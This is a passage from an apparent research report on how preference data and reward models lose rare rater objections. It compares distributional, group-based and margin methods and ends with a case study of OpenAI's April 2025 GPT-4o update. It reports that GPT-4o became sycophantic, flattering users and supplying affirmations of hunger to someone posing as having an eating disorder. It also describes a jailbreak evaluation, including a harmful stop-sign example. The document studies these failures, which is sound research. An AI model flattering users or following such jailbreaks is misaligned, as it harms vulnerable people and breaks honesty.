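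AI judges behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the Arena-Hard benchmark's standard instructions, which allow ties. In MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8 per cent of the pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1 per cent of those on which they agreed. They also looked at prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data where one response complied, the other refused, and the human raters disagreed. The judge preferred the compliant response in 68 per cent of these cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. Some of the refusals were no doubt unnecessary, and newer judges may behave differently. Still, a developer who had replaced the raters with this judge would have lost most of the objections to complying, justified or not.

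Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref, so the smallest disagreement the dataset can record is one rater in four. If reward models cannot detect disagreement of that size in new pairs, they are unlikely to detect an objection that only 2 per cent of raters would make.

### Training on every rating, an average or a majority

The experiments so far have used scores. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether how disagreement between raters is handled changes what a language model writes. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see plenty of objectionable text.

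On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and their ratings differed on 85.3 per cent of the pairs. This rate is far higher than those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, partly because Ali and colleagues counted any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The researchers prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings and used DPO to fine-tune seven language models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses. The table shows the pooled change in toxicity scores from before fine-tuning.

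| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that developers who dismiss it as noise may be discarding an essential safety signal.

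The five data sets differ in size, which complicates the comparison. There are 5,475 toxicity ratings, but keeping one rating per pair leaves only 1,761. Requiring full agreement leaves roughly 260 pairs, and this small number may alone explain its poor result. DPO also learns from comparisons between responses, so Ali and colleagues had to convert the ratings into comparisons before training, which may have changed the proportions.

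Size does not explain why averaging did almost as well as keeping every label, though, since averaging leaves at most one label per pair, as majority voting does. A more plausible explanation is that an average reflects how strongly a dissenter feels. If two raters give a response 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 1, so the third rating has no effect. The average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so the dissenter moves the label by one step.

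In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept every rating but merged points on the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three, and 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree". The binary version, however, also left out neutral ratings, so the comparison between five points and three is cleaner, and it shows a modest benefit from finer ratings. Together the two experiments suggest that part of the benefit comes from recording how concerned people are, not only how many are concerned.

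This would help a rare objector mainly in a small panel. In a panel of three, one rating of 5 is enough to change the rounded average. If 2 raters out of 104 give a 5 and the rest give a 1, the average is 1.08, which rounds to 1. A developer could keep the decimals, but 1.08 would still look like a mild concern shared by everybody.

How the researchers combined the ratings seems to have mattered more than whose ratings they used. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The difference between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority rating was 0.084.

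It is uncertain whether the ranking of the five methods would hold for reward models, since DPO does not train one. Ali and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that, like ordinary RLHF, trains a model to increase a numerical reward. When they trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO. They did not compare the five methods using GRPO.

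The outcome measure also suits common harms better than rare ones. GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores matched human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time, which is probably good enough to compare averages across models. They would be poor at detecting one dangerous omission in a hundred polite answers, partly because an answer can be lethal without containing anything toxic.

None of these experiments isolates a rare, severe harm. If one pair in a hundred in Ali and colleagues' data had contained a danger that 2 per cent of raters notice, their 5,475 toxicity ratings would have included about one objection to it. An experiment on the medicine problem would have to add such objections deliberately, in a known proportion and about dangers that experts had confirmed. It could then compare the same five methods on equal amounts of data by counting how often the trained models give the missing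 warning on new prompts. A second run, with the same number of objections to tone, would show whether severity made a difference.

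## How well distributional and disagreement-aware reward models work

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot separate how good a response is from how much raters disagree about it. Researchers have tried to preserve information about disagreement by predicting a spread of scores, training a reward model for each group of raters, or changing how much a contested judgement counts. Some of these methods pick a safe answer in the medicine example when 2 per cent of raters object. But they don't learn how serious the objection is, so they would do the same if the 2 per cent had only disliked the answer's tone.

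### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning. In its mean-and-variance form, the reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats the value that a randomly chosen rater places on the response as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The loss on a comparison is

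loss = −log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 92 per cent of raters will prefer the response with the higher mean. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 68 per cent.

The categorical form makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It divides the scale into evenly spaced levels, ten of them between 0 and 1 in the experiments, and outputs a probability for each level. The loss is

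loss = −log Σ p(chosen at level i) × p(rejected at level j) × w(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of levels, and w is 1 if i is the higher level, ½ if the levels are equal and 0 otherwise.

Pairwise comparisons can reveal how widely raters' opinions of a response are spread, because a divisive response has an unusual win-loss record. If half the raters love a response and half hate it, it will win about half its comparisons against weak and strong opponents alike, whereas a mediocre response beats the weak ones and loses to the strong ones. In the researchers' simulation with numbered responses, raters split into two camps over responses above 0.8, and the distributional models correctly predicted wide spreads for those responses. The spread is meant to represent disagreement or other hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

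A developer can summarise the spread over a whole data set with r², a statistic borrowed from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means that the text of the responses accounts for almost all the variation in value, and a lower r² suggests hidden context. Rare objections barely affect r². If the mean scores have a variance of 1 and every response has an internal variance of 0.2, r² is 0.833. If the internal variance of one response in a thousand then rises tenfold to 2, r² falls to 0.832.

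Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that, before deploying a model, developers read individual responses with a wide spread of predicted scores. They also propose risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. They used the 0.01 quantile, the score below which 1 per cent of the predicted distribution lies.

### The test on jailbreak prompts

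A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks to test whether a distributional model could detect a conflict between two objectives. Their data came from Anthropic's 2022 collection, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two sets of prompts were so different that a reward model could infer from the prompt which objective applied. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other objective. GPT-3.5's labels were noisy, matching the original raters' labels only 63 per cent of the time when both used the same objective.

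The researchers trained reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
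|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The whole improvement comes from risk-averse scoring. Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by mean score. One prompt was for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal. But it also predicted a wider spread for the article, so the article's low quantile fell below the refusal's.

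The risk-averse mean-and-variance model made 9 fewer errors than the standard model, which could easily be chance with only 187 pairs. The categorical form made 22 fewer, which is less likely to be chance. Neither did nearly as well as the model trained only on harmlessness labels, though that model was no better than random guessing at judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that separate models for the two objectives would be ideal if developers knew which objective each rater had used. They offer the distributional method for data that lacks this information.

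The r² statistic also detected the mixture, as it was lower on the combined data than on either dataset alone. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer can compare values only within one type of model, because the categorical model's r² on harmlessness data alone was 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's on the mixture.

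This test makes objections relatively easy to detect, because about half the labels followed each objective. An objection shared by 2 per cent of raters would be much harder to detect. The researchers also scored existing responses rather than training a language model to maximise the low quantile, so the test can't show whether such a model would learn to produce harmful responses to which the reward model wrongly gives narrow spreads.

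### Risk-averse scoring in the medicine example

Suppose first that a distributional model has somehow learned every rater's true value for the friendly answer A, and that the plainer answer B is fixed at zero. The 980 raters who like A value it at 1, and the 20 who notice the dangerous interaction value it at −100. The 0.01 quantile of A is therefore −100, so risk-averse scoring ranks B above A. The table varies the number of objectors and the harm they see.

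| Share who object | Harm in units | Average value of A | Better on average | Choice at the 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | −1.02 | B | B |
| 2% | 10 | +0.78 | A | B |
| 0.5% | 100 | +0.50 | A | A |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | −4.01 | B | A |

The 0.01 quantile lets any group larger than 1 per cent of raters veto a response, even over a mild complaint, but does not reflect the objections of smaller groups. The 0.001 quantile would protect the 0.5 per cent group, but it would also give a veto to two raters in a thousand who dislike exclamation marks or press the wrong button.

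A real model has to infer the distribution from comparisons, and this loses the severity again. If 98 per cent of raters choose A, the mean-and-variance loss is lowest when

(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) = 2.05

because a normal variable falls below 2.05 standard deviations 98 per cent of the time. The model learns only this ratio, which, like the Bradley-Terry reward gap, does not depend on how serious the harm is.

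The ratio doesn't even determine which answer risk-averse scoring prefers, because that depends on how the spread is divided between the two answers. The 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. If all the spread belongs to A, A's 0.01 quantile is 0.27 standard deviations below B's score, and B wins. If A and B have equal spreads, A wins easily. B wins only if its standard deviation is less than about 11 per cent of A's, and comparing only these two answers can't show whether it is.

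Adding answer C, the friendly one with the warning, resolves this. Everyone prefers C to B, while 98 per cent prefer A to each. The model can fit all three results only by giving B and C nearly the same score, with almost no spread, and attributing the disagreement to spread in A's score. At the 0.01 quantile, C then ranks first, B second and A last. Bradley-Terry training on the same records puts A first, so the distributional model clearly does better here.

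The improvement depends on keeping the individual labels. With majority labels from panels of three, only 0.12 per cent of the records favour B. A's mean is then 3.04 standard deviations above B's, and its 0.01 quantile is still 0.71 above B's, so A wins. A also wins with individual labels if only 0.5 per cent of raters object. Real raters are also never unanimous about B and C, which would make it harder for the model to tell which response has the wide spread.

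The categorical form can represent a small group far below the rest, but ten levels are too few for the harm in this example. Suppose A is one level above B for the majority. The bottom of the scale is at most eight levels below B, but the harm would have to exceed 49 levels for the average to favour B. The scale would need at least 52 levels, and the model would need some way to learn where the objectors belong on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilise training. The bonus moves some probability to levels that no rater's choice supports, and the 0.01 quantile is sensitive to small amounts of probability at the bottom.

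Risk-averse scoring can reject the response most people prefer when tastes differ. One user in MultiPref asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Suppose 70 per cent of raters value an exuberant version 1 unit above a cautious one and the rest value it 1 unit below. The exuberant version is better by 0.4 on average, but its 0.01 quantile is −1, so a rule that scores by that quantile would choose the cautious one. A developer who used this rule for every prompt would favour responses that almost nobody dislikes. Limiting the rule to prompts about medicine or violence would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide which prompts qualify.

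### Detecting disputed pairs with real raters

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on disagreements between real people. Their mean-and-variance model uses every rater's label and its strength. A difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' values counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of raters in each category is close to the actual share. Because a rater who likes one response tends to like a similar one, the model sets a higher correlation between the two values when more raters declare a tie.

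The second model predicts what share of raters will give a single response each score from 1 to 5. It needs a data set in which people rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues could train it only on HelpSteer2.

They measured how well each model distinguished pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen disputed pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For Bradley-Terry models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement.

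| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Classifier of scores | n/a | 0.648 | n/a | 0.659 |

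The Bradley-Terry models were slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss detected some disagreement, but its accuracy on MultiPref was barely above chance. Zhang and colleagues' version kept the accuracy of a standard model and detected disagreement better, which suggests that developers could adopt it with little loss in ordinary performance.

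Even the best figure, 0.648, is low for finding rare cases. Suppose the detector's scores for disputed and agreed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, and it recognises dangerous answers as well as it recognises ordinary disputes. Suppose also that 100 of 100,000 pairs contain a danger that a few raters notice. A developer who reviews the 5,000 or so pairs that look most disputed would find about 13 of the 100. Finding 90 would mean reviewing about 77,000 pairs.

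These assumptions are probably generous, because the classifier's disagreement score is the predicted joint probability that raters give the response a 1 and a 5. If this is the product of the two probabilities, an even split scores 0.25 and a 98-to-2 split scores 0.02. A response that one rater in fifty objects to would then rank far below one that splits raters evenly over its length.

The normal distribution represents a small cluster of objectors poorly, even when raters report how strong their preferences are. Suppose 98 per cent slightly prefer A and 2 per cent significantly prefer B. The best-fitting normal distribution for the difference has a mean of about 0.92 and a standard deviation of about 0.44, which implies that fewer than one rater in ten million significantly prefers B. The objection appears as slightly more uncertainty about how much everyone likes A. The classifier could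 represent the same opinions exactly, as 98 per cent fives and 2 per cent ones. However, a rating of 1 would cover every degree of harm from a bad answer to a lethal one.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model judges the answers. They averaged its disagreement scores over responses from five leading models and read the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. The classifier can help reviewers find prompts where models disagree about refusing, though how much it helps depends on how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive examples from the benchmark or examining them separately. For training, they suggest removing disputed pairs or handling them specially.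 If a developer removed the disputed pairs, a better classifier would make the loss of the pharmacist's warning more likely.

### Distributional models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models can represent more complicated distributions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested one on HelpSteer2's individual ratings and found that raters' scores often form separate clusters instead of scattering around a mean. The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagreed more strongly. This is useful evidence because the ratings came from people and a normal distribution can't represent separate clusters. In the medicine example, a normal distribution with the true mean and standard deviation of A's values would put the 0.01 quantile at about −34 instead of −100. However, HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per response, so the smallest cluster visible for any one response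 is a fifth of its raters.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes a similar approach with AI judges, fine-tuning them to predict the full distribution of human judgements instead of one correct label. A judge trained this way could predict that a few people would object to an answer. It would still have to recognise from the text which answers prompt objections, so its training data would need enough examples of a rare danger.

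*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities for a set of ordered ratings as the distribution of scores. It argues that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. But the reported improvement of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent is in accuracy on standard reward-model benchmarks, which doesn't test that claim. The paper also interprets a wide distribution as low confidence in the model's judgement. A wide distribution could therefore mean that people disagree about the response or that the model is unsure, and only disagreement is evidence of an objection.

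The same paper adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to responses, which tie the scores to an absolute scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such labels because comparisons alone do not determine the means and variances of normal score distributions. Quality labels could in principle carry some information about severity. In the medicine example, though, most raters would label A good, so a single label per response would repeat the majority's mistake. The label would help if it came from the pharmacist, or if the developer kept each rater's label separately.

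### Giving groups their own reward models

A developer who knows which rater made each judgement can model each rater separately. Jury learning, which Gordon and co-authors proposed in 2022, predicts how individual raters would label an item and lets the developer choose whose predicted labels decide the outcome. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, describes jury learning as a rule that takes account of minorities but needs information about raters that the study's data set lacks. Many preference data sets also lack this information. According to the study, a two-to-one split may only mean that one rater misread the post.

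Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the jury idea to language models. Her method learns a small set of reward functions that all raters share, and weights them differently for each rater. A jury of these personal reward models ranks several candidate responses, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. The developer can inspect and change both the jury and the rule. In a proof of concept with simulated annotators from different centuries, the choice of jury and the choice of rule both substantially affected the results.

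A random jury would not help with the medicines. Twelve jurors drawn from the thousand raters would include no objector 78 per cent of the time, and a single objector would lose the vote under any majority rule. The developer would have to give pharmacists half the seats or a veto on medical questions. Even then, the model of a pharmacist might not predict the objection. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. If none of the ten concerned medicines, the pharmacist's estimated weights would probably resemble everyone else's.

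MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and co-authors, changes the training objective itself. It fits a reward model for each group and trains the policy to maximise

the smallest, over all groups, of (the group's average reward − the penalty for leaving the starting model)

This formula does not depend on group size. If the objectors form their own group and both groups' values are known, A is worth −100 to the objectors, so B beats A and C may beat both. This would hold even with one objector in a million, which no method based on averages or on the 0.01 quantile can achieve.

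However, the rule works only if zero means the same thing in each group's scores. Suppose training added 200 to every score in the objectors' reward model, which would change none of its predicted choices. A would then score 1 for the majority and 100 for the objectors, B would score 0 and 200, and the rule would choose A. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge in *SharedRep-RLHF* that comparisons don't determine each group's zero, and they assume a restricted form of reward function to make the groups comparable.

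They also found that the method fails when the worst-off group supplies little data. When they repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and co-authors on film reviews, the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results approached the majority's. This happens because the error bound for a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements from that group. The bound for a group that supplies 2 per cent of the data is therefore about seven times as large as one based on all the data.

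Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns common features from everyone's judgements and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brief answers, while the minority mostly wanted the tutor to ask guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

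| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | n/a | n/a | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps small groups considerably, though MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15 per cent. These minorities were simulated by computing labels from known scoring rules, and their preferences applied to every prompt. They also partly shared the majority's preferences, since both groups gave some weight to short reviews and to correct answers. A pharmacist's knowledge of one drug interaction is harder to learn through shared features, because the majority's judgements contain nothing that helps build the relevant feature.

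Identifying the right group may be the harder problem. MaxMin-RLHF can cluster raters by their choices when their groups aren't recorded, but a pharmacist who agrees with everybody about poems, recipes and travel plans will end up in the majority's cluster. Recording raters' professions would be more direct. This would work for dangers that a known profession recognises, but less well for those a rater knows about only from personal experience.

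### Adjusting margins and transforming rewards

Some methods keep a single score per response and change how training uses it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss that depends on how far raters would agree. Since most data sets have one label per pair, they asked Llama 3 70B for ten judgements of each pair and calculated

m = |votes for one response − 5| / 5

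which is 1 when all ten judgements agree and 0 when they split evenly. They subtract m from the reward gap inside the loss, as Meta did with stated preference strength for Llama 2, so training widens the gap on pairs that look unanimous and adds nothing on pairs that look evenly contested.

The researchers tested this on 150 pairs of responses. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's predictions. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer (0.802 to 0.799). The test was small, and it showed a modest improvement in predicting how popular a response will be.

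The method makes the result worse in the medicine example. If the language model misses the interaction, all ten of its judgements favour A and the margin is 1. With this margin, balancing the 980 records against the 20 gives a reward gap of 4.87 in favour of A, compared with 3.89 without it. If the ten judgements were independent and each had a 2 per cent chance of detecting the danger, all ten would still miss it 82 per cent of the time, giving the same result. Padmakumar and colleagues say their method does not resolve how to represent minority viewpoints fairly.

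Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, address a related problem, in which a high score for helpfulness conceals a low score for harmlessness. They borrow from economics the idea that an extra unit matters most to someone who has very little. In the version they tested, they replaced the harmlessness score r with

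ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r if r is 0 or below

before adding the helpfulness score. Consider a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another that scores 1 and 0.5. A plain sum favours the dangerous one by 2 to 1.5. After the transformation, the safer one wins by 1.41 to 0.

They trained two versions of Gemma 2B, one with this transformed reward and one with the plain sum, and had a language model compare the results. The transformed version won 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties and 52 per cent of those on helpfulness, so it was less harmful with no apparent loss of helpfulness. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61 per cent, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

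The transformation helps only if the harmlessness score is already low. If Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their harmlessness model on the thousand raters, 980 of them would see nothing harmful in A, so training would not push A's score below zero. Transforming that score afterwards could not restore the other 20 raters' objection, because averaging would already have removed it. If the developer instead applied the formula to each rater's value before averaging, and the majority valued A at 1, B would win once the 20 put the harm above 17 units, rather than 49. But the developer would need numerical values from every rater, with a zero that meant the same thing to all of them.

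## A deployed case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some of its testers had doubts, but early users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

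### The release and the withdrawal

Nearly everything publicly known about the decision comes from two OpenAI posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much fuller and is the only one that mentions the testers.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
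| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published the first post |
| Friday 2 May | Published the second post |

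The date of the first post comes from a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, so OpenAI could change it overnight without retraining the model.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example first reported by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

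Nobody has published a count of such cases. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's posts, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse, but its author also wants to know how often this happens. Even a very low rate could matter, because OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them used the updated model, a serious harm to one user in 100,000 would affect about 5,000 people.

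### How users' approval entered the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

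OpenAI's two posts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. In the first, OpenAI describes this feedback as a normal part of training its models and blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it says the update introduced the feedback as an additional signal. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, but outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

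A thumbs-up also differs from a pairwise comparison because the user judges only one response and usually never sees the more candid answer she could have had. She is often also the person at risk. Someone who asks for affirmations about hunger and gets them may well press thumbs-up, and then, unlike in the medicine example, there is no objection to outvote. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user is complaining about dangerous advice or a clumsy sentence.

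Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy partly as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make responses look better without improving them. Shapira and colleagues' theorem about preference training concerns the same tendency. But OpenAI hasn't said how it turned clicks into a reward, or whether its primary signal came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the mathematical results about such models apply to this case only by analogy.

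OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented calculation shows how several such changes can combine badly. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

Now suppose three changes each add 5 percentage points to the weight of user feedback. The last column of the table gives the share of candid answers after training at a tilt strength of 10, starting from equal odds.

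| Changes adopted | Weight of user feedback | Candid answer's lead | Candid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.40 | 98% |
| One | 25% | 0.25 | 92% |
| Two | 30% | 0.10 | 73% |
| Three | 35% | −0.05 | 38% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see it lower the share of candid answers by 6 points, which might look acceptable if the model had improved in other ways. All three changes together lower the share by 60 points. OpenAI usually tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them, so an interaction like this would show up only in tests of the combined model.

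It is unclear whether this happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train a version of the update with every combination of the changes, which means eight versions for three changes, and measure sycophancy in each. It has published no such comparison. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible contributor, since people often reward agreement, but OpenAI's posts don't establish that the update would have been safe without it.

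### What the tests and the testers found

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The subjects included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

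OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had trained the new model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, so this was a poor test of whether the training had gone wrong. Either a more helpful model or a more flattering one could have produced the same result.

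Average approval can also rise while a small group fares much worse. Suppose users approve of 90 per cent of the old model's responses. With the new model, approval rises to 92 per cent in 99 per cent of conversations but falls to 50 per cent in the other 1 per cent, where flattery is dangerous. Overall approval rises to 91.6 per cent. Approval in the dangerous conversations falls only if the people in danger disapprove of what they are told.

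The doubts came from OpenAI's internal experts, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable evaluations and A/B results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

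The testers' comments only loosely resemble the pharmacist's warning. OpenAI doesn't report any tester saying that the model would hurt anyone. The testers' doubts also may not have been rare. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many of them were uneasy.

The testers' judgements also took a form that reward models cannot use directly. A tester who says that a model feels off is describing a pattern across many conversations. A rater could reasonably prefer any one warm reply to a cooler one. The problem is a model that is warm and agreeable every time, even when it should disagree. A pairwise comparison cannot record this pattern, however carefully the developer preserves disagreement between raters.

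OpenAI therefore made two separate mistakes. In training, it gave too much weight to many small approvals, which is a failure of reward learning. Then, when deciding whether to release the update, it let favourable averages outweigh a few qualitative warnings from testers. A disagreement-aware reward model might have helped with the first mistake, but not with deciding how seriously to take the testers. Listening to them would have kept the update from users, though OpenAI would still have had to find out what was wrong with its reward.

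If a bad release would do 20 times as much harm as a delay, delaying makes sense whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 5 per cent. The A/B results shouldn't have lowered OpenAI's estimate of that chance by much, because users would probably have liked the model even if it was sycophantic. The testers' unease should have raised the estimate more if they rarely felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it doesn't say what testers thought of the others. If they had voiced similar doubts every time, overruling them was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

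All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. Its admission that it overruled its own experts is probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent that. The case shows that user approval can outweigh expert unease in a decision about a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and outsiders can't inspect the reward model to check what it had learned.

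### What OpenAI promised, and what it did later

In its second post, OpenAI promised to consider blocking releases over problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A ...". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. The earlier post had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback.

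The promise about small updates is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has since published safety documentation for at least some of them. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers an incremental release in August 2026 and includes evaluations of disallowed content and mental health, run at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, adds tests of deception and of performance in cases that users had flagged. In a test built from flagged cases, a complaint can count even when there are thousands of approving clicks.

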